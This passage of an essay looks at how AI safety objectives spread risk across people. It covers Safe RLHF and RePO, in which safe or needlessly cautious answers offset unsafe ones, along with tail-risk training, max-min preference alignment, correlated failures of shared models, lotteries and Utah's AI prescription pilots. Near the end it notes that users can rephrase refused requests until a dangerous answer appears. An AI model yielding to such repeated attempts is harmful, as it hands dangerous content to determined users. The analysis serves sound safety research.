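| Worst group | Minimise the largest L_g | 1 in a million | Depends on the groups |
| Individual limit | Minimise the average, but require Lᵢ ≤ c for every *i* | Meets a limit of 1 in 100,000 | Breaks that limit |
| Tail | Minimise η + (1/(αn)) Σ max(Lᵢ − η, 0), choosing the η that makes this smallest | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 if α is 1% |

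The worst-group objective works only if somebody has defined the right groups. If the designer knows about the drug interaction and treats the 1,000 people at risk as a group, version B scores one in a hundred. If the designer compares only men and women, and 500 of the 1,000 people are in each group, version B gets the same score as version A.

The tail objective doesn't require dividing people into groups. It applies the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which some trajectory planners use, to people's risks, and η is the cut-off for the worst-off fraction α. Here the worst-off 1% consists of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have a risk of one in a hundred, so the average risk in that 1% is one in 10,000.

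As in a planner, this works only if the designer keeps a separate risk figure for each person. A randomly chosen user has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in both versions, so the designer cannot distinguish the versions by measuring pooled outcomes.

### When safe answers offset unsafe ones

Language models learn much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that this second model scores highly. In 2023 Dai and colleagues introduced a version called Safe RLHF, which uses two scores. R(x, y) measures how helpful response *y* is to prompt *x*, and C(x, y) measures how harmful it is, with anything above 0 counting as unsafe. Apart from a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, the objective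 is to

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0,

where E stands for the average over prompts and responses.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out that safe answers can offset unsafe ones when a safety limit applies to the average. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second answer is unsafe. A model could therefore offset a dangerous answer by being needlessly cautious about a harmless question.

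Their remedy, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces every negative cost with 0 before averaging. The two costs become 0 and 5, and their average becomes 2.5, which exceeds the limit. During training, RePO sorts each batch of responses into safe and unsafe. It uses the safe ones only to make the model more helpful, and the unsafe ones to make it both more helpful and less harmful. The weight on reducing harm rises as long as unsafe responses appear, up to a fixed maximum.

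Peng and colleagues compared the methods on two small language models. They evaluated one set of responses with the cost model from training and used GPT-4 to evaluate responses to different prompts.

| Model | Training | Average cost | Unsafe, by the cost model | Unsafe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None of this kind | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
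| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None of this kind | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average harm score was well below the limit, yet almost a quarter of its responses were unsafe. RePO cut that share to 8.5%, but it also lowered the average harm score sharply, so some of the improvement may come from greater caution overall. The Alpaca results are better evidence because the two methods' average harm scores were close, yet RePO more than halved the share of unsafe responses. By the reward model's measure, RePO also made both models slightly more helpful than before, while Safe RLHF made them less helpful. GPT-4 judged more strictly and rated more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe.

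RePO stops safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones, but its rectified average doesn't reflect how concentrated the cost is. If one response in a hundred has a cost of 100 and the rest are safe, the average is the same as if all hundred had a cost of 1. This wouldn't matter if training removed every unsafe response, but in these tests it didn't.

### Stricter limits and rarer failures

An alternative to limiting the average cost is to forbid every response above the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) says researchers settled for the average because it is hard to keep the cost of every possible response below 0 with neural networks. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) defends the average on principle, arguing that a limit on each sample would make training focus on the single worst violation and become brittle. Its method adds a penalty only when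 the average cost exceeds the threshold. For costs of −10 and 5, the penalty is zero because the method averages the costs to −2.5 before setting negative values to zero. RePO sets negative values to zero before averaging, which gives 2.5.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) gives some evidence for separate limits. An average limit made a Llama 2 model more likely to refuse unsafe requests, but some prompts gained much more protection than others. On preference data, a limit for each example led to more uniform behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the finished model satisfies even an average limit. That paper's method offers a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability.

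Other researchers apply CVaR to a model's responses so that the model learns only from the worst ones, as *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. In tests reported in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained this way avoided harmful text better than one trained with standard RLHF.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) requires that a new model be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given harm score. If 2% of the reference model's responses score above 5, at most 2% of the new model's may, and the same applies at every other score. Neither the average nor any tail average can then be worse than the reference model's. But the protection is only as good as the reference model, and a new model could satisfy the rule while moving all its harmful responses to a different set of users.

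Very rare failures are difficult for all these methods, because a model can't learn from a mistake that never comes up in training. If one response in a million is dangerous, a batch of 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of containing one. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that simple tail training is wasteful, because learning from the worst 1% of responses requires generating and discarding the other 99%. Its method deliberately produces bad responses more often than the model normally would, so that training can make them less likely.

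### Users who want different things

All these methods rank responses. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) ranks groups of people instead. It starts from a proof that a single reward model can't represent groups whose preferences conflict, so it learns a separate one for each group. It then trains one language model to

maximise the smallest of F₁, F₂, …, F_k,

where F_u is the average reward of group *u*, again with a term that keeps the model near its starting point. This is maximin, applied to how well the model satisfies each group.

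Suppose 90% of users want short answers and 10% want long ones, and an answer is worth 1 to those who wanted its length and 0 to the rest. A model that maximises the average always writes short answers, so the majority gets 1 and the minority gets 0. The max-min model writes each kind half the time, so both groups get 0.5 on average and the overall average falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If a medium-length answer were worth 0.6 to everyone, the max-min model would write that instead, while the model that maximises the average would still write short answers.

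A max-min objective, which maximizes the score of the worst-off group, is attractive when a compromise exists. When none does, it can make a large group much worse off to help a small one, because it ignores how many people are in each group. It would also handle dangerous requests poorly. A group that wanted instructions for making weapons would give a cautious model a very low score, so the objective would push the model towards satisfying that group. A limit on harm therefore has to come first, and max-min can then apply to the options that remain.

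### When every institution fails the same person

A model can meet a limit on each person's risk and still be part of a system that fails some people repeatedly. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of these applicants (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) are refused by all three. If they all use the same model, the figure is 10%, although no lender has become less accurate.

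Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call it a systemic failure when every institution fails the same person. They measure the tendency with a ratio:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates).

A value of 1 is what independent mistakes would produce. In the lending example, sharing one model gives 0.1/0.001 = 100.

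To test whether shared training data raises this ratio, Bommasani and colleagues trained models on credit records and US census data. Some sets of models learned from the same people's records, while others learned from separate samples of the same population. The error rates were almost identical, but models with shared data generally failed the same individuals more often. Comparing racial groups revealed little of this effect, because the repeated failures fell on particular people within each group.

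Sharing a large pretrained model had less consistent effects. In the image tests, failures overlapped more among models trained from scratch than among models built on a shared one, the opposite of what the team had predicted. In the language tests, failures overlapped most with the method that left the shared model unchanged.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that systems already in use can fail the same people repeatedly. It also compared skin-disease models with board-certified dermatologists and found that the dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models'. Human experts can therefore also fail the same patients repeatedly, and replacing them with several models won't always make this problem worse.

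*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) considers hiring by firms that each interview a quarter of applicants. If twenty firms chose at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. Far more would get none if all the firms ranked applicants with the same language model. When firms used different models from one company, only slightly more applicants were left without an interview than when they used models picked at random.

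In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models from different companies on vacancies in 76 occupations. Each model chose between two applicants, and the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age. They ran the test before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Post-training raised the share of applicants excluded by every model from 5.6% to 17.3%.

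Much of this agreement arose because the models got better at matching applicants' skills to the job, so some of those applicants may have been weaker candidates. The differences between demographic groups are harder to defend. After post-training, exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, mainly because of age. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants, and a small bias does more damage when nearly every firm's software shares it.

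### Does a shared model exclude more people?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think this worry is exaggerated. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another that uses the same algorithm, since the runner-up at the first firm is the top remaining candidate at the next. They also check this with three candidates and two firms. If all rankings are equally likely, a given candidate is left jobless in 2 of the 6 possible rankings under a shared algorithm and in 12 of the 36 pairs of rankings under separate ones, which is a one-third chance in both cases.

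Raghavan helped start the debate with *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which showed that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse even when it is more accurate than the ones it replaces. This can happen because separate algorithms bring more information to the market as a whole. Hedden and Raghavan still find this argument partly convincing, but suggest that firms could get the same benefit by combining many algorithms into one.

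The argument about numbers is correct for jobs, because somebody has to miss out, but it doesn't apply to harms that nobody has to suffer. When three medical apps overlook the same drug interaction, no other patient benefits. A second opinion protects a patient only if the second app makes different mistakes, so apps that share a model don't provide that protection. Loans fall in between, because a bank can lend to more people if it finds more of them creditworthy.

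### Leaving part of the decision to chance

Where something really is scarce, institutions could avoid always choosing the same people by drawing lots. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, build their case on Broome's view that a fair chance partly satisfies a claim even when the claimant loses. If the claims to a place have strengths c₁ to cₙ, person *i* wins it with probability

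cᵢ / (c₁ + … + cₙ).

The draw then repeats among the others until no places remain. If two patients need the same kidney and have survival chances of 0.51 and 0.49, a ranking always gives it to the first, while the lottery gives them almost equal chances of receiving it.

But if the survival chances are 0.99 and 0.01, the lottery gives the kidney to the second patient one time in a hundred, and the kidney will then almost certainly be wasted. Jain and colleagues, who take this objection from Brad Hooker, respond with a partial lottery. People with the strongest claims receive the resource outright, those with the weakest get nothing, and only people near the cut-off enter the draw.

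Researchers tested a partial lottery on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. In the group studied, 44% were out of work that long, compared with 63.3% of the quarter with the highest predicted risk. Selecting by predicted risk therefore improved on random choice by about 19 percentage points. Drawing lots for half the places among people near the cut-off lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, or about 4% of that advantage. In simulations with more than two institutions, a partial lottery that lowered expected benefit by about 2% reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%.

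This is a small sacrifice, but the second result depends on each institution holding its own draw. If they all bought software that used the same random numbers, the same people would lose every time.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness calls for lotteries when claims are unequal. Broome finds it implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should get no chance, but they say he gives no argument for this, and fairness may require giving a job to the best candidate. They add that even if the ideal chances were 0.9 and 0.1, giving the job to the stronger candidate would come closer to those chances than tossing a coin would. A lottery also leaves as many people without a job as choosing the best candidate does.

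These objections work better against Broome's theory than against the argument from uncertainty. When a ranking is wrong about more than a third of the people it selects, a narrow lead near the cut-off is weak evidence of a stronger claim. Jain and colleagues recommend lotteries for some decisions but exclude criminal trials, where each defendant is entitled to a judgement on their own case. A lottery also wouldn't justify a danger that a designer could remove. Drawing lots for who gets the faulty version of a medical app would be fairer than giving it to the same people each time, but the designer ought to fix the fault.

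### Who goes first in Utah

The first people to use a new system are usually whoever signs up. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues initial prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone, and the AI chooses from a fixed set of topical treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages.

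| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every side effect or escalated case |

To move to the next stage, the company must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) gives a different schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

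The first 100 patients are the best protected, because physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches them. Patients in the second stage may use the wrong treatment for days before anyone notices. In the third stage, nine prescriptions in ten get no routine review. Much of the risk falls on patients who join after the checks have loosened, unlike in a staged update to a fleet of cars, where the first passengers bear almost all of it.

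Later patients depend instead on what the earlier stages revealed, and those stages will reveal little about rare harms. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among 500 patients. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Such tests are good for measuring how often physicians agree with the AI, but less useful for learning how patients fare on the treatment.

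The 95% target is also an average. Suppose the AI agreed with physicians about every patient with light skin but only half of those with dark skin. If one patient in ten had dark skin, overall agreement would be 95%. The state could require 95% agreement in each group, though 100 patients would include too few from a small group to measure agreement accurately.

In other respects, the patients are better placed than a cyclist beside a self-driving car. They chose to take part, they pay $4.99 a month, and they may avoid a long wait for a dermatologist. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the Utah office's agreement with Nolla, bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. If a cream causes a bad rash, compensation can make up for most of the harm. Acne is therefore a sensible place to start, but this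 is a weak argument for extending the scheme to drugs that can kill.

An earlier pilot in Utah lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board sent a letter urging officials to suspend it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state says it included board members in planning the acne pilot.

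Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects to staged designs because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". But reviewing every prescription forever would remove most of the savings that are supposed to widen access, so it is better to ask how much evidence should be required before each reduction in review. Another Utah pilot, which uses Legion's AI to renew prescriptions, has stricter requirements. The AI hands patients over to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts or mania. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with it in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. These stricter thresholds are appropriate because a mistake in this treatment could be much worse.

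### Where driving is a poor guide

A trajectory planner can estimate the chance of a collision from positions and speeds, but no comparable formula gives the chance that a paragraph of medical advice will lead to harm. Testing is only a partial solution. To be 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in a million leads to serious harm, a developer would need about three million test conversations with no serious harm. Real users may also ask different questions from those tested. Jain and colleagues add that most events in a person's life happen only once, so nobody can check whether an individual's predicted risk was right. Two equally accurate models may also give very different risk estimates for the same person. A limit on each person's risk is therefore a limit on an estimate, and the designer needs a margin for error.

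The harms also differ in kind. A planner's harm scale covers physical injuries, while a general-purpose chatbot can give dangerous advice, leak a secret or insult someone. Safe RLHF reduces these harms to a single cost, so a reduction in insults could offset an increase in dangerous advice. Setting a separate limit for each kind of harm would prevent this without requiring anyone to decide how many insults equal an injury.

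A system may also fail to detect some of the people it puts at risk. A car's sensors miss some pedestrians, but a chatbot usually has no information about anyone except the user. If somebody uses it to write a convincing scam, the victims don't appear in the conversation. Neither an average over users nor a measure of user satisfaction counts them, and satisfaction might even rise.

Finally, users adapt. Someone who is refused can rephrase the request and try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one, so a limit that looks strict for each response is weak against a determined person. Job applicants adapt too. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model in which a single algorithm gives all applicants the same target, which makes it more rewarding to improve their scores without improving their work. They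 point out that applicants can also focus on outwitting one firm's algorithm when there are many. The designer's estimate of a risk before release may therefore be inaccurate a few months later.

### What a designer has to specify

The designer of the medical app first has to decide whose risks count. Patients' risks do, and so do those of other people a patient might infect after following bad advice. These other people get no benefit from the app, which is a reason to set a stricter limit on the risk to them. Risk should be measured per person rather than per response, and the tests should deliberately include people with rare conditions, because a random sample will contain hardly any of them.

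The period over which risk is measured matters just as much, because small risks add up. At one in ten million per answer, a patient who asks ten questions a day runs an annual risk of about one in 2,700. A yearly limit for each person would account for this. Each person's total should also carry over when the app is updated, rather than reset to zero.

One baseline is the care each person would get without the app. The app may add risk for someone who would otherwise see a good doctor within a week, but it may greatly reduce risk for someone with no doctor. As with self-driving cars, the designer should therefore check each group separately and also compare the app with other versions the company could have built at a similar cost.

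The designer needs to limit total expected deaths as well as cap each user's risk. If ten million users each face the maximum risk of one in 100,000 a year, we should still expect 100 deaths a year. The designer must also decide what the app does when no answer meets the cap on individual risk. Refusing to answer could be the most dangerous response for someone with chest pain and no doctor nearby, so the designer has to estimate the risk of refusing, as with any other response, and make sure the app can direct that person to emergency help.
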